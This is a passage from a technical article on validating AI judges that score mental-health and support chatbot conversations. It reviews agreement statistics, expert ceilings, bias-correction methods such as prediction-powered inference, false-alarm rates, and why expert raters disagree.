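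| Attribute | ICC, consistency | ICC, absolute agreement | Judge's average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Relevance | 0.31 to 0.73 | 0.14 to 0.74 | +0.05 to +0.43 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
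| Helpfulness | 0.73 to 0.90 | 0.39 to 0.74 | +0.43 to +0.75 |
| Understanding | 0.36 to 0.87 | 0.18 to 0.81 | +0.03 to +0.40 |

On empathy, the clearest case, all four judges ranked the chatbots much as the experts did but scored them more than half a point too high on a five-point scale. The consistency figures alone would make the judges seem nearly interchangeable with the experts.

The judges' performance did not divide neatly between cognitive and affective attributes. They did best on guidance and informativeness and worst on relevance and safety, all of which are cognitive. Badawi and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance may need expertise that the judges lack, but the narrow range of scores in the sample is a simpler explanation. The experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots ran only from 4.46 to 4.96, while their guidance scores ran from 3.07 to 4.51. When scores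 are this close, small errors can change the chatbots' ranking. The judges' squared errors were smaller on safety than on any other attribute. Neither result shows whether a judge would notice a rare dangerous reply.

These ICCs also measure agreement on each chatbot's average score over all 1,000 messages, not on individual replies. Averaging removes most of the noise in single ratings. That is the right test for comparing chatbots, but a supervisor relying on the score for one conversation should expect much lower agreement. Each ICC compares only nine sources of replies, so it is imprecise despite the 70,000 ratings. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet's empathy scores, for example, the consistency ICC was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96.

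Badawi and colleagues classify each result as good, moderate or poor mainly by the width of its interval, and they take the cut-offs from the widths in their own data. GPT-4o's scores for guidance count as "good" under this rule, although the scores were 0.77 points too high and their absolute agreement with the experts was 0.48.

### The expert ceiling

Whether a kappa of 0.6 between the judge and experts is good depends on how well the experts agree with each other on the same task. That agreement, called the expert ceiling, is the usual benchmark.

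*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares how well language models agree with experts to how well experts agree with each other on each criterion. The study used 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support, 50 for each of four published or newly designed rubrics. The rubrics have 21 criteria in total, such as whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more. Three experts scored all the conversations, producing 3,150 annotations, and three language models produced the same number. Crowdworkers produced 2,844.

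Across the criteria, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts' median score and the chosen judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro), and 0.33 for crowdworkers. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for crowdworkers, but its criterion-by-criterion results yield 0.33.) Crowdworkers were also more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 criteria. In nearly half of the conversations where the experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding.

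The judge tended to agree more with the experts on the criteria where the experts agreed more with each other. Experts agreed most on things they could point to in the text, such as questions and advice, and least on things they had to infer. Their median agreement was 0.76 on whether a reply explored the person's experiences, and the judge's was the same. The experts' median was only 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of those experiences.

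One important exception was whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, where agreement was 0.35 to 0.51 between pairs of experts but 0.17 between the judge and experts. A service would probably want to catch this fault more than any other on the list, and the median of 0.60 does not show that the judge was bad at detecting it. The 21 results are also not fully independent. Experts gave such similar scores for whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, accepted or seen that these criteria measured nearly the same thing.

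Kumar and colleagues use the same data to argue against relying on F1. The experts' average F1 was 0.64 on the three-level rubric and 0.32 on the seven-level one, mostly because exact matches are harder on a longer scale. Collapsing the seven levels into two does not solve the problem, because F1 then depends on the cutoff. For one criterion, F1 between an expert and the crowd ranged from 0.45 to 0.95 across cutoffs.

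As in the second VERA-MH study, the main comparison favors the judge, because it compares the judge with the median of three experts but compares the experts with each other one at a time. Comparing each expert with the other two combined would have been fairer. The experts also had little or no training on the rubrics, and a trained team would probably have agreed with each other more.

*Automating the Observer OPTION-5 measure of shared decision making*, by Selvaraj, Yen and colleagues, used transcripts of 287 consultations between 12 surgeons and women with early-stage breast cancer. Two trained raters had scored the recordings from 0 to 100 on a five-item rubric, which includes whether the surgeon explains the options and asks what the patient prefers. The researchers chose their prompt on 40 consultations and tested it on the other 247, where GPT-4o's totals correlated with the raters'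 average at 0.64 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's at 0.59. The two raters' totals correlated with each other at 0.77.

Selvaraj and colleagues treat 0.77, the correlation between the two raters, as the highest correlation any judge could achieve, and conclude that GPT-4o reached 83% of it. But they compared GPT-4o with the average of the two raters' scores, which is more reliable than either rater's scores alone. The Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of that average at about 0.87, so a judge that measured the underlying quality perfectly would correlate with it at about 0.93, the square root of 0.87. GPT-4o reached 69% of that maximum. Comparing GPT-4o with each rater separately would probably give a correlation of about 0.60, lower than the 0.77 between the raters. Both estimates assume that the two raters were equally good and erred independently. GPT-4o's scores are useful for research on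 large numbers of consultations, but the gap between it and a trained rater is wider than the paper's percentages imply.

The totals also hide large differences between items. Agreement on the item about asking for the patient's preferences was 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.73 between the raters. The raters agreed most on explaining the options, at 0.80, but GPT-4o reached only 0.31 on that item, so disagreement among experts can't explain all of a judge's failures. GPT-4o was also lenient by 0.25 points per item on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with a difference of 0.10 between the two raters.

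### Why matching the experts can prove little

Selvaraj and colleagues split their test consultations by how closely the two raters' totals matched. Where the raters were within 10 points of each other, GPT-4o's correlation with their average was 0.75, and the raters' correlation with each other was 0.98. Where they were further apart, GPT-4o's correlation fell to 0.53 and the raters' to 0.56. GPT-4o's correlation therefore rose from 77% to about 95% of the raters', even though its scores were a much worse guide to the raters' average, because the raters' own correlation fell more.

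When experts barely agree with each other, as in the first VERA-MH trial, a judge needs very little skill to agree with them equally well. Doing so shows only that the judge is no worse than another unreliable rater. It makes sense to fix the rubric or the training, or to accept that the criterion is contested, before testing any judge on it.

Human agreement needs checking as a benchmark even when it is high. *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* compared a judge with sixteen people on ten selected sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons for changing a habit such as drinking. The judge's ICC was 0.96 against the sixteen people's consensus, while the ICC among the sixteen was 0.87. The gap between these figures overstates the judge's lead, because a consensus of so many people contains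 very little random error. By the same reasoning as before, a typical member of the panel would score about 0.93 against the average of the other fifteen, which reduces the judge's lead to about 0.03.

*Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* used AI students and AI patients for most of its tests. One part of the study used conversations between people, in 133 transcripts of counselling videos labelled as high or low quality. The judge's answer matched the label for 91.7% of them. The labels came from the context of the original videos, not from anyone who had scored the counselling. Telling a good session from a bad one is also much easier than placing a session on a five-point scale. The percentage means little without knowing how many transcripts had each label. If four in five were labelled high, a judge that always answered "high" would be right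 80% of the time. The result is encouraging, but only as a first check on human counselling.

### A test of whether the judge can replace an expert

None of these statistics has a pass mark for the judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon and colleagues, 2025) provides one by comparing the judge with each expert in turn, using the remaining experts as the standard. Suppose three supervisors, Ana, Ben and Chloe, have each scored the same 100 conversations.

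1. Leave Ana out. For each conversation, work out how well the judge's score matches Ben's and Chloe's, and how well Ana's score matches theirs. For categories, the match is the share of the two who gave the same answer. For numbers, it is the size of the typical gap.
2. Count how often each does at least as well as the other, with ties counting for both. If the judge is closer in 15 conversations, Ana is closer in 20 and they tie in 65, the judge's figure is 80% and Ana's is 85%.
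3. Allow for cost. Experts are expensive, so the test takes something off Ana's figure, and the paper suggests 20 points for experts. The judge now needs to beat 65%. A t-test checks whether its lead could be luck. Here the judge trails by 0.05 with a standard error of about 0.059, so the statistic is (0.05 − 0.20)/0.059, or about −2.5. That is well beyond what luck would usually produce, and the judge wins against Ana.
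4. Do the same for Ben and Chloe, with a correction for running several tests at once. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts, which here means two of the three.

The test has the advantage of holding each expert to the same standard as the judge, which removes the mismatch in the studies of empathy and breast cancer. It also gives a decision instead of a number open to interpretation. In the paper's experiments, 50 to 100 conversations were often enough when the allowance was 20 points.

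The result depends heavily on the allowance, though. In the example, the judge did worse than Ana more often than it did better, and still won. With an allowance of 10 points, it would not have won. The paper suggests 10 points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts, because experts' time costs more. That is reasonable for labelling research data, but in a clinic it gives the judge the most leeway where mistakes are likely to do the most harm. A service would do better to set the allowance by how much an error would harm a client. The standard version also counts every conversation equally, so a missed threat of suicide counts no more than a disagreement over a greeting.

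On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six language models passed the test with at least one prompt. In one dataset, four experts assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer young people. GPT-4o won against three of them overall. When the researchers tested the ten aspects of support separately, all six models did well on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the others, which tended to need more emotional intelligence or a better grasp of the person's situation. A service that ran only the overall test would have missed these failures and used the judge for all ten aspects.

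The procedure needs the same experts to score every conversation, which busy clinics can rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The test draws a random sample of conversations, with three human scores for each, and computes Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one of the three scores with the judge's, computes alpha again, and repeats this process hundreds of times, drawing a new sample each time. The judge passes if the swap is very unlikely to raise disagreement, defined as 1 minus alpha, by more than 10%. If three people have an alpha of 0.70, their disagreement is 0.30, so the limit with the judge included is 0.33, which is an alpha of 0.67.

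Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including several recent ones, on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt. Models could fail even when people agreed closely. On a dataset about loneliness, people reached an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of their three labels with a model's lowered it to 0.61 or less.

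The researchers also simulated a judge that answers at random. It began to pass only when the human alpha fell below 0.1, because the permitted loss grows as people disagree more. They recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. That is a low minimum, chosen to keep out random answers, and meeting it doesn't show that a single score is reliable enough to act on.

### What a validation report should contain

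The most useful thing a team can publish is the judge's agreement with experts on each criterion, alongside the experts' agreement with each other on the same statistic. Overall figures hid the judge's trouble with dismissive replies, with surgeons' explanations of the options, and with four of the ten aspects of support for queer young people. The report should also include the four counts behind each kappa for yes-or-no criteria, and the average difference between the judge's and the experts' scores for scales.

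Every figure also needs a confidence interval. In the first example, with 100 conversations and nine fails, the 95% interval around the kappa of 0.27 runs from about zero to nearly 0.6. For the sample with 50 fails, the interval is roughly 0.63 to 0.89. Intervals for more complicated statistics usually come from the bootstrap, which recomputes the statistic on many random resamples of the data. It should resample whole conversations or cases, because the scores within one are related. The 82,500 pairs of decisions in the *ClinConsensus* study by Zheng and colleagues come from only 250 cases, and treating the pairs as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is.

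Studies should report results for borderline conversations separately, because small scoring errors there can change decisions. Selvaraj and colleagues report that their judges clearly separated consultations scoring above 50 from those scoring below. But about 65% of their consultations scored either 25 and under or 75 and over, and a judge can separate the two groups by getting only those easy cases right. If a service plans to act on scores below 3, it should report how often the judge and the experts fall on the same side of 3 when the experts' average is between 2.5 and 3.5.

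Severe cases need separate results because they are too rare to show up in an average. These results should include the share of the experts' worst-rated conversations that the judge also caught, and the number of conversations it flagged wrongly. Catching 3 of 9 severe failures is compatible with a true detection rate of about 12% to 65%. Catching 30 of 90 narrows that range to between 24% and 44%, which is a strong reason to use stratified sampling to include more severe cases.

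## Correcting the judge's totals and flags for its known errors

A judge can agree well with experts and still give the wrong total if most of its mistakes run in one direction. Suppose the support service also grades whether each helper agreed on a next step with the person, and the judge passes 6,200 of the 10,000 conversations, or 62% (invented numbers again). The supervisors settle on a grade for 200 conversations drawn at random. They pass 100, and the judge passes 95 of those, but it also passes 30 of the 100 that the supervisors failed. Agreement is 82.5% and kappa is 0.65, which many papers would call substantial. But 30 of the judge's 35 mistakes are undeserved passes, so 62% is too high.

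Higher agreement doesn't remove the problem when someone compares two chatbots or two groups of staff. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran ordinary significance tests on simulated judge scores for groups that did not differ. With pass/fail scores and a kappa of 0.81, about 37% of the tests found a difference, when only 5% should have. With graded scores, false positives were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small consistent bias looks significant when a judge makes few random errors.

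### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of the conversations passed by experts that the judge also passes, here 95 of 100, or 0.95. Specificity is the share of the conversations failed by experts that the judge also fails, here 70 of 100, or 0.70. The judge's pass rate is the sum of its deserved and undeserved passes:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

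Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.62 + 0.70 - 1}{0.95 + 0.70 - 1} \approx 0.49$$

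So about 4,920 conversations deserve a pass. The judge passes roughly 4,680 of them and 1,520 of the others, which makes 6,200.

The denominator, 0.65, is also the fraction of a real difference that remains in the raw scores. If two chatbots had true pass rates of 40% and 60%, this judge would give them 56% and 69%, a gap of 13 percentage points instead of 20.

The correction is only as good as the two error rates. If specificity is really 0.60, the same 62% implies a true rate of 40%. That is well within the range of bad luck, because a specificity of 0.70 measured on 100 conversations is compatible with anything from about 0.60 to 0.78. An honest interval has to include this uncertainty, as in the formula that Lee and colleagues use, shown here without its small-sample adjustments:

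$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

Here $p$ is the observed rate over $n$ conversations, $\theta$ is the corrected rate, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are sensitivity and specificity, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of conversations that the experts passed and failed. The raw 62% has a narrow 95% interval, 61% to 63%, that excludes the corrected rate. The corrected interval runs from 41% to 57%. About 80% of the corrected rate's variance comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so having the judge grade another million conversations would barely narrow the interval.

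Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 expert labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. But the corrected rate in that example is zero, and their method cuts the interval off at zero, which narrows it. The support service would need a little over 500 labels for an interval that narrow.

A bootstrap can replace the formula. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, checked GPT-5.4 on 164 pairs, then used it to classify 65,704 pairs as similar or not. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap rounds drew a new sample of papers and new values for GPT-5.4's sensitivity and specificity.

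If the service ignored the judge and used only the supervisors' 200 grades, its estimate would be 50%, with an interval of 43% to 57%, slightly narrower than the corrected estimate's interval. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. They likewise found that none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat one from the same number of human labels alone.

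### Prediction-powered inference

The service can get more out of the same 200 grades with prediction-powered inference. The judge scores every conversation, experts score a random subset, and the average gap between their scores on that subset is used to correct the judge's total. Of the 200 conversations in the subset, the judge passed 125 and the supervisors passed 100, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. Subtracting that gap from the judge's overall pass rate of 62% gives 49.5%.

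A tuned version starts from the experts' pass rate and uses the judge only to adjust for an unrepresentative sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{experts' rate} + \lambda \times (\text{judge's rate on the rest} - \text{judge's rate on the subset})$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the experts'. For a useless judge, $\lambda$ is near zero and the estimate is close to the experts' own rate. Here $\lambda$ is about 0.68, so the estimate is 50% + 0.68 × (62% − 62.5%), or 49.7%.

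| Method, with the same 200 expert grades | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw total | 62% | ±1.0 points |
| Experts alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 49.2% | ±7.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 49.5% | ±5.6 points |
| Tuned version | 49.7% | ±5.2 points |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this advantage over the sensitivity-specificity formula holds generally for large random samples, and tested it on Chatbot Arena votes. They used human votes on a random tenth of each set, fewer than 50 votes, and repeated the test 1,000 times. The tuned version's 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about 90% of the time. The sensitivity-specificity formula's intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost uninformative. For some combinations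 of judge and chatbots, the intervals around the raw scores never contained the true rate.

How much the judge adds depends on the squared correlation $\rho^2$ between its scores and the experts'. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of expert grades that the combined data are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.45, so 200 expert grades out of 10,000 are worth about 358. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.2 and preferably 0.4, with at least 30 expert grades for each chatbot or group. Researchers should not use those grades to adjust the judge's prompt, as with any test set. The subset also has to be random. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of the method don't allow researchers to pick the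 next item to label based on earlier results. Some newer versions do allow this.

The same subtraction works for average scores. Suppose the judge's warmth scores average 3.9 overall and 4.0 on the subset, where the supervisors' scores average 3.4. Subtracting the 0.6 difference from 3.9 gives a corrected average of 3.3. This correction can't be used to identify which conversations the judge scored too high.

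### Correcting individual scores

A supervisor who wants a better score for each conversation can use regression, which learns from past cases what score experts tend to give when the judge gives a 4. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, also use the judge's written reasons. Their method leaves the judge unchanged, turns its reasons into a list of numbers $\phi(e)$, and combines them with its score $b$:

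$$\text{predicted human score} = w \cdot \phi(e) + v\,b + c$$

Regression estimates the weights $w$ and $v$ and the constant $c$ from conversations or texts that people have already scored. If the judge's score is the only input and its weight is positive, regression can change the level and spread of the scores but not their order. Adding the reasons as inputs lets it change the order too.

On summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7, training on 859 human scores cut one judge's average squared error from 6.35 to 2.63, which reduced its typical error from about 2.5 points to 1.6. Its correlation with human scores barely changed, from 0.317 to 0.323, and two measures of how well it ranked the summaries got worse. With a different judge, the correlation and both ranking measures fell. On a second dataset, of answers rated for helpfulness, all three measures improved for both judges.

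Regression greatly reduced the error on the summaries by correcting the judge's overall level, but it did little to separate good summaries from bad ones. The correlation of 0.323 and error of 2.63 imply that the human scores had a variance of no more than about 2.9. Giving every summary the average human score would therefore have produced an error of about 2.9 or less, close to the regression's result. Regression also tends to pull uncertain scores towards the average, so a clinic looking for its worst sessions may find that hardly any get a 1.

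Regression and prediction-powered inference can be combined. In simulations, Chen and colleagues first estimated the average true score for each level of the judge's scale, then corrected the total. This gave narrower intervals when the relation between the judge's scores and the true scores was nonlinear.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Now suppose the judge flags conversations in which the helper gave dangerous advice, which happens in 1 of every 1,000. Suppose also that its sensitivity, the share of real failures it flags, is 100%, and that it wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable conversations. Out of 10,000 conversations, it flags all 10 failures and about 100 others. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are real failures, is 10/110, or about 9%.

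$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{failure rate} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{failure rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{failure rate}) \times \text{false-positive rate}}$$

Pinterest uses LLM labels to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Missing a tenth of the violations would lower the total by only a tenth. The team therefore writes its prompts to keep false positives as low as possible while still catching enough violations. False flags are also a problem for tools that check papers for invented references. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), if 2% of references are invented, only one in every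 six to ten references flagged by the best tools is actually invented.

The sensitivity-specificity formula is unreliable for totals this small. In the example, the judge flags 1.1% of conversations and the formula correctly gives 0.1%. If the false-positive rate were 0.9%, the formula would give 20 failures instead of 10, and at 1.1% it would give zero. Measuring that rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 acceptable conversations graded by experts.

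Supervisors can read all 110 flags with far less work than it takes to count the failures the judge missed. If they read 300 unflagged conversations and found no dangerous advice, up to about 1% of the unflagged conversations, nearly 100, could still contain some.

### MagicSchool's false alarms

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, an American company whose AI tools serve millions of teachers, changed 21 judges whose many false alarms were wasting its analysts' time. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a pupil's crisis or praising poor work. The judges' flags go to analysts who decide whether to change a product, while a separate system alerts teachers in real time.

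For each judge, the team chose one of three AI models and the number of runs, up to five. A case reached the analysts' main queue only if it failed every run. The team also rewrote most of the rubrics so that only clear and serious failures counted. For example, the old rubric for flattery could fail a response for three phrases of praise. Under the new one, a response failed only if the praise was obviously excessive and crowded out the teaching, and five phrases alone were not enough.

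On 2,482 simulated cases, the old judges raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real failures, a precision of 0.6%. The new judges raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real failures, a precision of 49%. They found more real failures partly because the team had made some rubrics stricter about particular failures. In a separate synthetic set, the new judges caught all 570 severe failures, while the old judges' detection rates had ranged from 73% to 100%.

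The fall in false alarms is too large to be due to chance, but 49% is not an estimate of precision on real traffic, because the team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases. The team also checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but the new ones entirely by hand. At least 30 of the 43 correct flags were for responses that were cut off or badly formatted, so the 49% shows little about the precision of flags for unsafe or poor teaching.

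Requiring every run to agree means missing some of the less obvious failures. If each run had an independent 90% chance of catching one, all five would catch it only 59% of the time. MagicSchool keeps the cases where runs disagree in a separate record, which suits a queue for product decisions, but a crisis service would need someone to read them.

The synthetic severe cases can't show how often the judges miss severe failures. The team dropped borderline cases and, for most categories, kept only those on which several AI judges agreed with the human reviewers, so a perfect score partly reflects how the cases were chosen. The 79 student-safety cases are better evidence, because people wrote the failures by hand and didn't select them by whether models agreed. Even a judge that detects all 79 could have a true detection rate as low as about 95% on cases like those, and for the judge with only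 12 cases the lower limit is 74%. These figures don't cover kinds of failure the team didn't think of.

Synthetic cases may also sound unlike real people. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots in high-risk mental health conversations, compared its simulated patients with 50 real conversations. But the studies that supplied the real conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison covered only simulated patients with no risk.

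### What the corrections take for granted

A team that reuses old expert grades assumes that something about the judge has stayed the same. Suppose the true pass rate at the support service falls from about 49% to 20%, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't change. The judge now passes 43% of conversations. The sensitivity-specificity formula correctly gives 20%, while subtracting the old gap of 12.5 points gives 30.5%. Lee and colleagues prefer the older sensitivity-specificity formula for this reason. With a fresh random sample of expert grades, prediction-powered inference is better.

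The older formula also fails if the new conversations are harder to judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two AI models on biology exam questions, where Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for guessing, was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The raw scores put Gemma 13 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with an interval of 19 to 49, which wrongly ruled out a Gemma lead.

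Tuned prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, put Gemma 15 points ahead. The direction was right, but the estimate was three times the true difference, which fell outside the interval of 6 to 24 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and making weaker claims when that accuracy is low. A service comparing its old and new chatbots therefore needs expert grades for both. It also needs new expert grades when the judge changes, since a vendor's upgrade cut the pass rate of one MagicSchool judge from 97% to 11% in a day.

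Every method here also treats the expert grades as correct. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, two clinicians disagreed on some grades, and switching from one clinician's grades to the other's in those cases changed one of the judge's measured error rates by 9.8 percentage points. The intervals in this section don't include uncertainty in the expert grades. If the supervisors are too lenient about what counts as a next step, the corrected 49% will also be too high.

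## Finding out why experts disagree and what to do about it

The support service's two supervisors gave different warmth scores to 92 of 200 conversations, and the scores alone don't show why. One supervisor may have been tired. They may have understood "appropriate warmth" differently or pictured different people in the chat. Or they may have agreed about the rubric and the person but wanted different things from a helper. Only this last kind of disagreement makes the criterion contested. The other causes are faults in how the service collected its scores, and they need different fixes.

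### Four causes and a test for each

Carelessness includes slips, fatigue and wavering over borderline cases. To measure it, the service can return some transcripts to the grading queue a few weeks later for the same supervisor to score again. In a hypothetical example, supervisors change their own pass or fail grade on 10% of the repeats, while two supervisors differ on 25% of transcripts. Two people with identical standards and the same inconsistency would still differ on about 10%, so something else must explain the other 15 points. If supervisors remember their first grades, the 10% will understate their inconsistency.

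Much of the apparent disagreement between experts may come from each expert's own inconsistency. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. On atypia, a borderline finding, they agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. The paper also cites a study in which agreement between pathologists on such cases was 48%, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

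Researchers can test whether a criterion is vague by rewording it and seeing whether agreement rises, as it did when Nakamura and colleagues rewrote their Cold War instructions. Preferably, though, raters would be randomly assigned to the old or new wording.

A similar experiment can test whether raters disagree because they lack information. In this one, half the raters also learn the person's age or read their earlier messages. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI explains that a request can look ordinary on its own but mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. Raters who see only the request have to guess the context, and they may guess differently.

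If the supervisors still disagree after all this, the service should interview them about specific conversations they scored differently. People are good at inventing reasons afterwards, so the interviewer should turn each explanation into a prediction. If a supervisor says she fails any reply that gives advice before asking a question, the prediction is that she will fail every such reply in the next 50 transcripts. If she doesn't, her explanation isn't the real reason for her scores.

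### Three psychiatrists, 360 replies

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) combined scoring with interviews. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD, varying how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it. Four AI models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages. Three certified psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session and then scored all 360 replies separately, without knowing which model had written them. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, with a written description of every level, which produced 8,640 scores.

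| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
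| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Jafari and colleagues follow the convention that an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and every ICC for a single psychiatrist is well below that.

The psychiatrists' disagreement was among the highest on topics where mistakes matter most. Their scores were typically 0.598 points from their mean on replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on replies about self-harm. Only replies about hallucinations had more disagreement than those about suicidal thoughts, at 0.602. They agreed most on ADHD, at 0.461. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is probably real, but its 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.26 points, so it could be tiny.

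Much of the disagreement went in one direction, whereas carelessness would have scattered the differences both ways. Across all eight qualities, psychiatrist A averaged 4.19, B 3.76 and C 3.64. A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The gap was widest on boundaries, meaning how clearly the chatbot explains its limits and points to professional help. A averaged 3.82 and C 2.13, and C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2.

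In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the psychiatrists described three standards. Psychiatrist A put safety first and was fairly content with any reply that would not hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, so a safe but cold reply could fail because the person might close the chat and not come back. C wanted replies to take account of the person's culture and circumstances. C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the chatbot reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional, while A gave them if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

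Jafari and colleagues conclude that the experts hold coherent but incompatible views of good practice, which more calibration would not reconcile. The researchers also worry that long discussions would produce conformity instead of independent judgement. The interviews explain the boundaries scores well, but the evidence for incompatible views is weaker for the other scores.

C gave the highest averages on both harm items, 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C saw the most danger. But in their published rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so C apparently thought the replies were almost harmless. These scores could still fit a rater whose complaints were about quality, but Jafari and colleagues don't offer that explanation. A narrow range of scores may also have lowered the ICCs on harm.

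The negative alphas are also less alarming than they look. Jafari and colleagues write that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low, but a constant difference in strictness can produce a negative alpha too. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though they never ranked two replies in opposite orders.

Even the dispute over boundaries is partly about wording. In the rubric, a 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care when needed. A 2 is for a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A reply that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. Psychiatrist A seems to have rounded such replies up, and psychiatrist C seems to have rounded them down. If the rubric asked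 separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help, the psychiatrists would probably agree almost perfectly on both questions. They would still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the source of the disagreement would be clear.

The study also has only one psychiatrist for each standard, so it can't distinguish a school of thought from one person's habits. All three trained in the United States, and they used a new rubric to judge single replies to invented messages. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so the study doesn't test for carelessness. The researchers used the interviews to look for explanations of patterns they had already found in the scores.

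The clinicians in the second VERA-MH study reached an alpha of 0.77, so poor agreement on suicide is not inevitable either. The two results are compatible because people can apply a rule consistently even if they disagree about whether it is the right one.

### Physician disagreement in HealthBench

HealthBench offers a much larger sample. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 29,511 cases from it, each consisting of a medical conversation, a chatbot's reply and one criterion that physicians marked as met or not met. The cases cover 34 criteria and have 60,896 marks from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

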